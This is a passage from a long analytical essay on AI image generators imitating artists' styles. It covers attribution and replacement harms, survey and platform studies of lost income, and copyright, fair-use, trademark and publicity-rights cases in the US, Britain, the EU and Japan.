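The identity argument runs together false attribution, loss of control and being made replaceable, which are separate harms and not equally serious.

False attribution happens when people believe that an artist made something she didn't. Sarah Andersen, who draws a popular black-and-white webcomic, dealt with this before image generators were widely available. Far-right trolls edited racist messages into her comics, and she had to explain to angry readers that the messages weren't hers. In one case, the trolls kept her drawings and changed only the text, using a typeface that she found a convincing imitation of her handwriting. She later learned that image generators could mimic parts of her style. Andersen (2022) writes in *The Alt-Right Manipulated My Comic. Then A.I. Claimed It* that this erased the humanity from her art by "reducing my life's work to an algorithm".

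The trolls did their damage without AI, but they had to start from comics she had already drawn. A generator would let them make new ones. Goetze describes the early AI imitations of her work as crude, which offered some protection. Most of that protection is gone because the generators of 2026 can imitate a style from a few examples.

False attribution is the clearest of the three wrongs, because it deceives people and doesn't depend on any theory of style. Jiang and colleagues count damage to artists' reputations among the harms of image generators. But a clear label would prevent most false attribution, and many people who share a picture "in the style of" an artist aren't pretending the artist made it.

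A label does much less about an artist's loss of control over what their style is used to say. In another essay in the same series, Bonner describes an artist who would refuse to lend her style to a brand or cause. Someone may use it that way regardless, and people may still associate her with the result. If she objects in public, she draws more attention to it. One of Bonner's examples is Matt Furie, whose cartoon frog Pepe became a far-right emblem, though that involved a character rather than a style and happened mostly without AI. The White House's Ghibli-style picture of an arrest is a closer case. It exploited the gentleness of Hayao Miyazaki's films even if viewers knew he hadn't drawn it.

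Artists can't have complete control over such uses. A parodist also uses an artist's manner to say things she would hate, and parody would hardly be possible if it needed her permission. If, as Riggle argues, a style expresses an artist's ideals, using it to promote something she opposes misrepresents her far more than using it for a picture of someone's cat. Parody usually makes it obvious that the artist is the target, whereas an advertiser uses her appeal to sell something. She therefore has a strong claim against political propaganda and advertising, and a weak one against most private uses.

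Being made replaceable is a separate issue, because it doesn't depend on what the pictures convey or whom viewers credit. An illustrator in China, who used the pseudonym Zhang, agreed to draw 65 sketches for a company at 120 yuan ($17.70) each. The company liked the first and paid for it. Days later, MIT Media Lab's *Is the panic over AI art overblown* reports, the company told him that it was using an AI tool instead and showed him one of the results, which he thought was "pretty good". Each AI image cost the company 2 cents, so 65 would have cost about $1.30, compared with about $1,150 for Zhang's sketches.

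AI imitation is understandably humiliating for artists. One artist in the *Glaze* survey said AI art "made me think about all the years I spent learning art", and 88% of the artists expected AI imitation to discourage new students. But a client can replace an illustrator with any good enough picture, whether or not it looks like hers, and people aren't usually wronged just because someone else can do their job more cheaply.

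Imitation strengthens the complaint, because an illustrator's style is often what made her hard to replace, and her own pictures made the imitation possible. An employee who has to train his successor is at least paid for it and can resign. Goetze adds that companies undermine artists' self-respect when they systematically ignore artists' wishes, because self-respect depends partly on respect from others.

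Most of this concerns the use of her work without consent, so it supports the labour argument more than the identity argument. Apart from that use, she is left with the unpleasant discovery that she is less distinctive than she thought. A gifted human imitator could cause the same discovery without doing anything wrong.

### What if the artist agreed, or is dead?

If developers trained a generator only on pictures whose makers had agreed to it, the charge of theft would fail, because step 4 would be false. Much would depend on who gave the permission, since the owner of a picture may not be the person who made it. For example, a developer could have licensed some of Mengert's pictures from clients such as Disney without her consent.

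Goetze thinks that royalties would not make image generators fair, because the generators would still produce pictures fast enough to take artists' opportunities away. That may be true, but it is then a complaint about automation, and weavers or typesetters could have made a similar one. Artists disagree about what they want. One quoted in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* proposed a tax on using AI art from models trained on artists' work, which would compensate artists but would not let them refuse the use of their work.

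The identity argument can apply even when the training data is licensed. Suppose a company trains a generator entirely on licensed pictures, none of them by Sarah Andersen. A user could still upload one of her comics as a reference, or describe her style closely enough to approximate it. The company would owe her nothing for training, but the user could still put a racist message into what looks like her comic. Even an artist who has licensed her own pictures hasn't necessarily agreed to this, so a fair licence would deal separately with learning from her work and speaking as her.

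Both arguments weaken after an artist dies, though not immediately. The Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi, known for drawing enormous scenes from memory, died on 3 October 2022. Within days, a developer released a model trained on his drawings and called it a homage. Many artists were furious. Kim could no longer lose commissions, but his family and colleagues were grieving, his work was still in copyright, and he had never had a chance to say what he thought of such a model.

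None of this applies to Van Gogh. Goetze counts public-domain works among the things anyone may build on, so the labour argument gives no reason to leave Van Gogh's paintings out of the training data. He can't be replaced in his job, and nobody alive knew him. Some people think one can still disrespect a painter who died long ago. An essay from the Prindle Institute considers this complaint about software that turns an existing painting into a simple video game, whereas a new picture in Van Gogh's style doesn't alter any of his own. The main wrong someone could still do with the new picture is to sell it as a lost Van Gogh, and the main victim would be the buyer.

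## Do imitations cost artists work and income?

An illustrator who loses a commission to an image generator is poorer whether or not anyone has wronged her. How often this happens is a factual question, but people who argue about it tend to run together three effects:

- A client uses a generic AI picture instead of hiring an artist.
- A client gets an imitation of a particular artist's style instead of hiring that artist.
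- Imitations change demand for the artist's own pictures, either by crowding them out or by making them better known.

Only the last two depend on imitating someone's style, and most of the evidence concerns generic pictures.

### What artists report

The simplest way to find out whether artists have lost work is to ask them. The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems* describes a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British union that includes illustrators. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* covers a 2026 survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, and The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* covers a survey in Japan by the Nikkei newspaper and a freelancers' association. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed artists mostly in North America and Europe for *How Professional Visual Artists are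 Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, and asked those they recruited online for evidence that they were professionals, such as a portfolio.

| Survey | Date | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors | January 2024 | 787, including many writers | A quarter of illustrators had lost work to AI |
| Jiang and colleagues | October 2025 to January 2026 | 378 | 54% said AI had reduced their income, and 61% reported disruption to their job or business |
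| Association of Photographers | January 2026 | About 600 | 58% had lost commissioned work to AI |
| Nikkei | March and April 2026 | About 300 | 22% said AI had reduced their income in the past year |

The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports a separate Japanese survey in which about 12% of respondents had lower incomes. Only 2.7% had lost more than half their income.

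These results differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. A photographer who lost one job to AI and found another would count among the 58% but might not report a lower income. The people who reply also differ from those who don't. The Society of Authors approached 12,500 people (Barone, *Society of Authors*), so only about 6% answered. Jiang and colleagues recruited largely through one researcher's social network and told people that the survey was about AI's effects on their workplace. 99% of participants disliked generative AI, and the researchers acknowledge that people with strong negative views may have been more likely to respond.

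Some published figures are also misleading. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026) says that members' income is "down by 142%", which is impossible. The average loss that members blamed on AI had risen by 142%, from £14,400 to £34,900. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports from the same survey that overall income rose by 10%, even though the number of commissioned pictures that members licensed fell by 65%. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* describes a 2026 report in which 37% of the Society of Authors' illustrators had lower earnings because of AI and 26% had had commissions cancelled or redirected. These figures seem to repeat answers from 2024, so they don't show what has happened since.

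Artists' incomes were also falling before image generators existed. CREATe, a research centre, surveyed British visual artists for DACS, a society that collects royalties for them. Among those who worked mainly as artists, median income from self-employment fell by 47.5% after inflation between 2010 and 2023, to £12,500. Image generators reached the public only near the end of that period, so some artists may blame AI for losses that had other causes.

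### Fewer jobs for freelance designers

Better evidence comes from comparing people affected by image generators with similar people who were affected less. Suppose weekly postings for logo designers fall from 100 to 75 after a generator comes out, while postings for work it can't do fall from 100 to 90. Logo postings would presumably have fallen to 90 anyway, so the generator accounts for the drop from 90 to 75, or about 17%. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

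In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu used the method on job postings from a large freelancing site. After Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 appeared, postings for graphic designers and 3D modellers fell by 17% compared with postings for jobs that need more manual skill, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*.

Xiang Hui and colleagues instead followed individual freelancers on the site Upwork. They found that those who offered design, image editing and art got fewer jobs and earned less after image generators came out. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that high-quality freelancers suffered too, though the effect on them was not always statistically significant.

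*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), however, notes that Jing Liu and colleagues found no such effect on image work, perhaps because the generators of the time were too limited. All three studies concern early generators, so the effects may well be larger now. None shows whether clients switched to imitations of particular artists.

### A stock-image site that let AI in

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, had better data because they could see what people bought as well as what artists made. They studied a large website that sells stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists use. In December 2022, the site announced that it would accept AI-generated images if sellers labelled them, but it still banned AI-generated images featuring brands, such as Starbucks or Chanel. This let them compare searches like "tennis ball",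 where AI images could now appear, with searches for brands, where they couldn't. They collected 1,841 search terms and about 3.3 million images.

Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives the latest estimates:

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

Buyers gained, since they bought far more pictures at the site's fixed prices. People selling AI images gained too. Sales of pictures made without AI fell by about the same proportion as the number of artists making them, so the artists who continued may have sold roughly as much as before on average. Most of the loss would then have fallen on those who stopped. Some of them may have switched to AI rather than left the site, and Goldberg suggests that those who left tended to make weaker pictures.

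In the 2025 version of the study, the effects varied by subject. In small niche markets, production shifted almost completely to AI. Artists who made pictures of people were less affected, possibly because the site required a signed release from anyone shown, which is harder to get for a face that AI invented.

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The 2025 version put the rise in total sales at 39%, less than half the newer figure. Goldberg and Lam also couldn't count sales, because they knew only whether each picture had ever sold. An artist who left the site would have stopped uploading brand pictures too, which would make the comparison understate the damage.

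### Illustrators on Pixiv

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studies Pixiv, a Japanese website where artists share anime and manga pictures. Posting is free, and artists use the attention to sell subscriptions, commissions and books. On 3 October 2022, NovelAI released a generator that specialised in anime pictures. By November, AI produced 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics, because the generator couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel. The paper therefore compares about 675,000 illustrators with about 60,000 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the release.

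Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists'. The fall was 14.3% for illustrators who mostly linked their posts to commercial sites and 9.4% for the rest. The most active 1%, who had posted about 12 or more pictures a month, cut back by about 15%, while the least active half posted 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI may have helped these less active artists with sketches and details. Fewer than 0.5% of the established artists switched to posting mainly AI pictures. Newcomers posted most of the AI pictures, at 15 a month each, compared with fewer than two for an established illustrator.

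Bookmarks per illustration fell by roughly 30% relative to comics. This figure could overstate the loss if some viewers moved from illustrations to comics. Illustrators who faced the most AI competition began to avoid tags common on AI pictures and to draw characters from more franchises.

Pixiv's data don't include income, and artists may post less for reasons other than lost customers. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* compares two Chinese art sites. Artists posted less on one after it launched an AI generator, and more on the other after it banned AI art. The researchers conclude that artists were reacting mainly to what each policy implied about the site's commitment to them. Some of the drop on Pixiv may likewise have come from discouragement or protest, although the loss of bookmarks suggests competition mattered too.

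### Who has gained?

The same generator may have brought other artists more work. Hackers leaked NovelAI's model three days after its release, and it spread quickly in China, where people had little access to foreign generators. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) examined 197,068 orders on Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers commission artists. They compared full-length drawings of anime characters, which the model did well, with wallpapers, which they thought it did badly.

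Zhang and colleagues report that prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These figures can't all be right, because 2.21 times as many orders at 36% of the price would bring in 20% less money. Zhang and colleagues treat differences in logarithms as percentages. Their coefficient of −0.643 for price actually means a change of e^−0.643 − 1, or −47%. The same conversion gives a 235% rise in orders and a 76% rise in revenue, which are consistent with the 47% fall in price.

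Most of the growth came from people ordering pictures for personal use, and artists who had joined before the leak won 97% of the completed orders. They earned about half as much per order, although some of the new orders were probably simpler. An artist would have needed to work much faster to end up better off, perhaps by using AI.

This is the best evidence that cheaper pictures can bring in new customers for human artists, but it compares only two categories, so anything else that made character drawings more popular than wallpapers that winter would look like an effect of AI. The data also end in February 2023, when customers still needed an artist to make the changes they asked for. Today's generators can make many of those changes.

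Newer evidence of gains comes mostly from companies with an interest in the answer. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), OpenAI and Upwork report that fixed-price jobs involving AI have budgets about 52% larger than other jobs in the same category and month. These jobs may pay more because they are bigger, though, and they include much besides illustration. An Upwork researcher told Axios (*AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study*, 2025) that graphic designers who use AI image or video tools earn more, but they may have been more successful to begin with. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) finds rising demand for dedicated creative roles in US job postings, which would help employees but not necessarily freelance illustrators.

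Using the tools doesn't protect people from losing work to them. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of the 11 used AI, and seven said it was replacing human work. One designer, Mostafizur Rahman, said that a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI at most 15 minutes, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result.

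### Do imitations of an artist replace that artist?

None of these studies measures whether artists lose commissions to imitations of their own style. The surveys mostly measure worry about this. According to the European Writers' Council, 86% of respondents to the Society of Authors' survey were concerned about AI mimicking their style, voice or likeness. Publishers Weekly reports that Chris Haughton, a children's book illustrator, got Midjourney to produce a squirrel in his own style. A publisher could do the same, but his example doesn't show that any has.

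There is better evidence that people want imitations and would pay for them. *Generative AI and Artists* (Wang, Bell and colleagues, 2023) found artists' names in 45.7% of about 1.5 million different Stable Diffusion prompts. Fifty artists accounted for more than half of the prompts with names, so any harm from this kind of imitation probably fell mostly on a small group, some of whom were dead.

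Wang and colleagues then asked 200 people to choose between T-shirts with AI-generated designs, priced from $9.99 to $19.99, and used their choices to estimate how much more people would pay for a design when the prompt had named an artist. Alphonse Mucha's name added $7.52 and Ansel Adams's added $3.44. Frida Kahlo's seemed to subtract $2.71, though that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. In a second experiment, 168 people chose wall art in a wider range of styles, and naming an artist added $4.67 on average.

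An artist's style can therefore make an AI picture more valuable, at least in hypothetical purchases. But the participants could not choose to buy the artist's own work. Someone who would pay $5 extra for a T-shirt in an illustrator's style might never have hired her, in which case she has missed a possible royalty but not lost a commission. The risk of losing commissions is greater with clients such as magazines and advertisers, who do hire illustrators for their style.

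Researchers could have tested directly whether imitation reduces artists' work and income when generators still depended on their training data to imitate a style. Early versions of Stable Diffusion needed a few hundred of an artist's pictures in that data to imitate the artist by name. Researchers could compare the later incomes of illustrators who had slightly more or slightly fewer pictures than that and had earned similar amounts before 2022. If imitation by name takes work from artists, those with more pictures should have earned less. A similar test would be much harder with the generators of 2026, because users can upload a few examples of almost anyone's work.

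### What happens to demand for the originals?

There is some evidence from Pixiv that AI pictures draw attention away from existing work. To estimate the loss, Kim and colleagues took pictures posted before NovelAI's release and compared each one's monthly bookmarks before and after the release, allowing for the picture's age.

The loss was also greater where there was more competition, which Kim and colleagues measured by dividing the number of new AI pictures a month for each franchise by the number of illustrations it used to get. They estimate that a franchise that gained one AI picture for every ten of its earlier illustrations lost about 11% more bookmarks per picture than a franchise that gained none. The link between competition and artists' uploads was much weaker and could be due to chance. The bookmark result isn't quite about style, since a fan looking for Pokémon pictures may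 care more about the character than about who drew it.

Imitation might also bring an artist publicity, as Greg Rutkowski first hoped. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility and the opposite one, that imitations dilute an artist's brand, but they didn't test either. One illustrator and printmaker in Jiang's survey said that the spread of AI art "just brought me more customers" and showed that people care about handmade things. This artist was describing a reaction against AI pictures in general, not publicity from being imitated.

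AI pictures can also make people suspicious of human ones. Another illustrator in the survey said that people online now look at art less to enjoy it and more to work out whether AI made it. A third artist had seen others face false accusations of using AI, and now records most of their own work in progress as proof.

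## Does the law protect a style?

An illustrator who could prove that she had lost commissions to imitations would still have to show that somebody had broken a law. Copyright protects an artist's expression but not her ideas, and judges usually count style as an idea. The illustrator may still have a claim about how a company trained its generator, about a picture that too closely resembles one of hers, or about a seller who implies that she approved an imitation. By late 2026, courts had settled few of these questions for image generators.

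### Why judges usually leave style unprotected

Copyright protects the particular way an artist expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. *When Style Becomes Substance* (Yi, 2026) uses a tree as an example. Anyone may paint a tree with leaves, but the size, colour and shape of the tree in one painting are that painter's expression. This rule lets artists build on one another's work. If the first pointillist had owned the technique of painting with small dots of pure colour, nobody else could have used it without permission until 70 years after his death, under today's terms.

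Judges also tend not to protect an individual artist's style. The painter Maya Hayuk, known for overlapping rays of bright colour, turned down a request from Starbucks's advertising agency to work on a campaign. Starbucks then ran advertisements that also used such rays, and she sued. In 2016 the judge dismissed the case because the advertisements and her paintings shared only raw materials that any artist may use.

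In *Elements of Style*, Sobel (2024) calls the slogan "You can't copyright style" meaningless at best and probably wrong, partly because lawyers use the word "style" as loosely as everyone else. A federal court in Michigan confirmed in 2020 that nobody can own a genre such as anime. But Sobel defines an artist's style as the cumulative effect of many expressive choices, and courts already accept that copyright can cover an original combination of elements even when it covers none of them alone. In one music case, an appeals court upheld a finding of infringement based on five such elements. Sobel sees no reason to treat a combination of line, colour, lettering and viewpoint differently.

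Judges comparing two works are supposed to identify the specific features they share and also ask whether an ordinary person would find the works similar as a whole. Judges find it harder to separate the features of a picture than those of a novel, where they can list plot, characters and dialogue. Judge Lewis Kaplan wrote in a 2005 case about photographs that the line between idea and expression "breaks down" for visual works, because an artist's idea is partly to show a particular subject in a particular way. The illustrators in Porquet's study said much the same about their own work.

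### Steinberg's view of the world

Sobel's main example is *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures*. In 1976, Saul Steinberg drew a cover for *The New Yorker* that shows the world as a self-centred Manhattanite might see it. City blocks fill the foreground, the rest of the United States is a dull rectangle beyond the Hudson River, and China, Japan and Russia are small shapes on the horizon. Columbia later advertised its comedy *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster that showed the view in the opposite direction, towards Europe and Moscow, with the film's characters in front.

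The judge ruled for Steinberg in 1987 without a trial. The judge reasoned that nobody could own the idea of a short-sighted New Yorker's map of the world, but that the two pictures had a "striking stylistic relationship", and style is "one ingredient of 'expression'". The similarities included the high viewpoint, the sparse detail in the distance, the colouring of the horizon, the handwritten lettering, and the drawing of windows, cars and signs, some of which a viewer could mistake for Steinberg's.

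After this ruling, it is hard to argue that style never counts. But Columbia had imitated one particular picture, and the judge also relied on what both pictures showed. If a generator drew a supermarket in Steinberg's sketchy line, with no skyline, river or horizon, little on the judge's list would apply, and a claim by Steinberg would look much more like Hayuk's.

Sobel answers that courts regularly find protected expression in a group of works, instead of always comparing one work with one other. They do this most readily for characters. In 1995, a California court stopped a Honda commercial whose hero resembled James Bond, a character built up over 16 films. This approach would help an artist with recurring characters more than one with a recurring palette. Sobel is describing the law rather than recommending it, and grants that there are powerful arguments for narrower protection.

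### One generator, three legal questions

Suppose a company trains a generator on 300 of an illustrator's pictures. One user then gets a near copy of her best-known book cover, and another gets a new picture of an airport in her style. A US court would treat these as separate events.

| What happened | What the court would ask | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company copied 300 pictures for training | Was the copying fair use? | Judges disagree |
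| A user got a near copy of the cover | Is the expression substantially similar, and who is responsible? | The test is old, but companies dispute their responsibility |
| A user got an airport in her manner | Does it share any protected expression? | Usually lawful |

The illustrator may care most about the airport picture, but her copyright claim is weakest there. Her best chance of stopping such pictures is often to challenge the training that made them possible.

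### Is training fair use?

Fair use is a defence in US law that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. Most of the argument about AI concerns the purpose and the market.

The US government made the case for AI companies in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the lawsuits that newspapers and authors have brought against OpenAI. It argued that training is "transformative", which favours fair use, because a news article informs or entertains readers, while a company copies the article to teach a model statistical patterns in language. Two California judges had taken the same view of language models in June 2025, and one of them, William Alsup, called Anthropic's training "spectacularly" transformative.

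These rulings concern text. Visual artists can point to a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which Warhol based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The court held that when Warhol's foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine, the use had much the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, and that this counted against fair use. A company that sells illustrations on demand likewise has a purpose close to an illustrator's. The Department of Justice would reply that training a model and producing pictures with it are separate uses, which a court must judge separately.

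The Third Circuit, the first appeals court to rule on AI training, took a less generous view than Alsup. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on 2,243 headnotes, short summaries of points of law, from its rival Westlaw. On 29 September 2026 the court held that this was not fair use. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, reads the decision as depending less on the model than on its purpose, which was to compete with Westlaw.

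*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court should not have protected the headnotes at all. The court itself stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The decision also doesn't bind the California courts hearing the main cases about image generators. It probably matters most to people like Ogbogu Kalu, whose model could compete directly with the illustrator he imitated.

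### Do lawful imitations count as market harm?

Suppose a greeting-card artist sells 1,000 cards a month. A company trains a generator on her cards, its users make 50,000 cards in her style, and her monthly sales fall to 700. None of the new cards is close enough to any of hers to infringe. In a dispute about the training, a judge has to decide whether the 300 lost sales count against the company.

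In a May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office argued that the law refers to any effect on the potential market, and that generators could dilute a market with works of the same kind. It mentioned harm from pictures in a similar style, even when they don't infringe, and admitted that this was uncharted territory. Under this theory, style would still not be protected, but the loss from style imitation would count against the person who copied the originals.

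Judge Vince Chhabria adopted the idea a few weeks later in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a suit by authors over the training of Meta's language models. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the authors lost because they had too little evidence of dilution. Chhabria added that training without permission would be unlawful in "many circumstances", and that the ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

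The Department of Justice calls this reasoning "deeply flawed". It argues that the fourth factor covers only sales lost to a substitute that contains the author's protected expression. Copyright doesn't protect genres or styles, it says, so it shouldn't prevent competition from work that shares only these. The Department gives the example of the American writer Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. By Chhabria's logic, it says, she would have owed Hemingway something every time she published.

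Chhabria had already answered a similar comparison by pointing out that teaching people to write doesn't enable one person to produce countless competing works in almost no time. The fourth factor measures the effect on the market, and Didion's typing had almost no effect because she could not have flooded the market for short stories. The Department's stronger point is that it is odd for the law to let anyone imitate a style but penalise a company because its customers did so.

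An artist whose name people type into prompts can answer this better than most, because her loss comes from the copying of her own pictures and not just from there being more cards. But she would need to prove that loss, and studies of AI's effect on artists' work have not separated it from the effect of competition in general. The Department also claims that cheap imitation benefits the public. Its example is a writer with little money who can generate an image for an article "which otherwise might require a photographer or license", so the writer's saving may be an image maker's lost income.

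The next ruling on dilution may come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing the OpenAI cases. In a September motion, OpenAI (2026) argued that dilution is not a harm the law recognises. At the end of October, dozens of outsiders asked to file briefs, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). Midjourney and Runway, which make image and video generators, supported OpenAI, while law professors and some AI start-ups supported the authors.

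### The cases about pictures

The best-known case about image generators, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, was still far from a decision in late 2026. Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued in January 2023. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their claims that October, and they filed again with seven more artists, including Greg Rutkowski. They argued that Stable Diffusion contains "compressed copies" of their work. In August 2024, as The Art Newspaper (2024) reported, Orrick kept the trademark claims but dismissed those for unjust enrichment and breach of contract. He also let the copyright claims proceed, but did not yet decide whether the model contains the artists' pictures in some form.

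The copyright claims are against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. Midjourney alone also faces claims under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false endorsement. Judge Orrick will hold a hearing on whether the artists can sue on behalf of a larger class and whether either side should win without a trial. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the hearing has moved from November 2026 to February 2027 and then to 29 September 2027. Orrick has set no trial date but wrote that he did not expect to allow further delays.

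A newer case directly concerns the difference between expression and manner. EVOX Productions, which photographs cars, sued Stability AI and others in July 2026. It says that about 104,000 of its pictures were in the LAION collections behind Stable Diffusion. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that in October Stability AI described EVOX's claim as an attempt to protect a photographic "look" made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. Stability AI also argued that training was fair use, that users make the pictures, and that EVOX had missed the three-year deadline to sue, since the model and the collections were public by October 2022. The court planned to hear these arguments on 11 January 2027.

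Stability AI's "look" argument is probably strong for car photographs. A white background is the obvious choice for a catalogue, and courts give less protection where the subject leaves few choices. In 1978, the Third Circuit found that a wildlife painter who had sold the copyright in a painting of cardinals did not infringe it by painting cardinals again, partly because he had to get the birds' feathers and anatomy right. Sobel objects that the judges mistook a realistic style for no style, since real cardinals aren't flat, shadowless or set against pure white. Even if EVOX loses on this point, an artist with a more unusual combination of features might win on it. Richard Avedon's portraits, for example, also had white backgrounds but are instantly recognisable.

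An artist who sues over a single AI output still has to show which protected features it shares with her work. A freelance artist accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to turn his pictures into covers for novels by Sandra Brown. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that a New York judge dismissed the claims in July 2026 because the artist had not shown substantial similarity. Judging by the headline, the dismissal may not be final.

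Large companies have an easier time when their property is recognisable. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing Midjourney over pictures of their characters, which courts have protected for decades. The studios still have to show that Midjourney is responsible for what its users make. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* describes a dispute over a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios say the ruling doesn't protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement.

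In April 2026, another judge let Getty continue its US case against Stability AI over more than 12 million photographs. Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reports that Getty's trademark claims also survived.

### Borrowing someone's identity

In many US states, people have a right of publicity, which lets them control commercial use of their name, likeness or other marks of identity. The most useful precedent for artists involves an imitated voice. Ford's advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a car commercial, and when she refused, it hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled for Midler, although the commercial used neither her name nor her picture. The judges wrote that "to impersonate her voice is to pirate her identity". The same court later sided with the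 television presenter Vanna White over an advertisement showing a robot in a wig and gown turning letters on a game-show board.

Yi argues that a recognisable style is part of an artist's identity, as a voice is part of a singer's. The analogy fits an advertiser that asks an illustrator to work on a campaign, is turned down, and generates the pictures instead. It fits most other imitations less well, because the *Midler* ruling covered a widely known voice that an advertiser had deliberately imitated to sell a product, and few illustrators are as well known as Midler. Federal copyright law also overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and a right to stop people making similar pictures comes close to such a claim.

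Crowell's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023) reports that Orrick dismissed the *Andersen* artists' initial publicity claims because they had not given facts to show that the companies used their names to advertise the generators. Musicians are now testing a related argument. According to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*, the singer Jason Isbell and others have sued the AI music company Suno for exploiting their identifying attributes.

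The artists' Lanham Act claims against Midjourney rest on what customers might believe. Midjourney's chief executive had shared a list of more than 4,700 artists whose styles the generator could imitate, and some of the artists say customers would take this as their endorsement. They also claim "trade dress", a distinctive overall appearance that tells buyers who made a product. They describe theirs as each artist's particular combination of recurring visual elements and techniques. This is about as close as anyone has come to asking a US court to protect a style as such.

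There is some precedent for protecting a style as trade dress. In 1992, a New York court temporarily stopped a company from selling pictures in the distinctive style of a series called "Women in Cafés". Sobel notes that a Georgia court took the opposite view in 1998. Trade dress protection would also be limited, because the artists must show that buyers are likely to be confused about who made or approved the pictures. A seller who clearly labels a picture as an unauthorised AI imitation would often avoid liability.

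In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024), a report on digital replicas (realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance), the US Copyright Office considered whether the law should also protect artistic style. It recommended a new federal right that would protect everyone against digital replicas during their lifetime, but advised Congress to leave style out, according to a summary by the law firm Schwabe. HHR Art Law quotes the Office's reason, that existing laws may be effective against "unfair or deceptive copying of artistic style". That is true of deception, but much less clear when an artist loses a commission to an honest imitation, which most of these laws were not designed to prevent.

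### Britain, the European Union and Japan

None of these places gives artists a general right in a style, but their rules on training differ considerably.

| | Commercial AI training on copyrighted pictures | Specific exception for pastiche |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Depends on fair use | No, though fair use can cover parody |
| Britain | Generally needs permission if the copying happens there | Yes |
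| European Union | Allowed if the developer has lawful access and the owner has not opted out | Yes |
| Japan | Mostly allowed, with limits | No |

Britain's rule on training is strict, but companies can easily avoid it by training abroad. Getty sued Stability AI in London as well as in the United States, but dropped its London claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, since the model did not store Getty's pictures. Getty then received permission to appeal.

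A week later, a Munich court reached a different result in a case about songs by members of a German music society. *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that the court found OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, because simple prompts could reproduce them. The two rulings are compatible, as the London judge had no evidence of memorised copies. Both suggest that a model that has learned an artist's style but can't reproduce any of her pictures is unlikely to count as a copy of them. A German appeals court has also ruled against a photographer who objected to the use of his picture by LAION, a non-profit organisation. The court held that an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, covered LAION's work.

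European judges sometimes protect more than exact copies. In 2012, a British court found that a tea company had infringed the copyright in a photograph of a red London bus against a black-and-white Westminster, although the company had taken its own photographs. As in Steinberg's case, the two pictures shared a subject and a composition as well as a treatment. In a December 2025 case about furniture, the EU's Court of Justice held that the later object must contain recognisable creative elements of the earlier one to infringe. A similar overall impression is not enough, so the ruling gives little support to anyone claiming a style.

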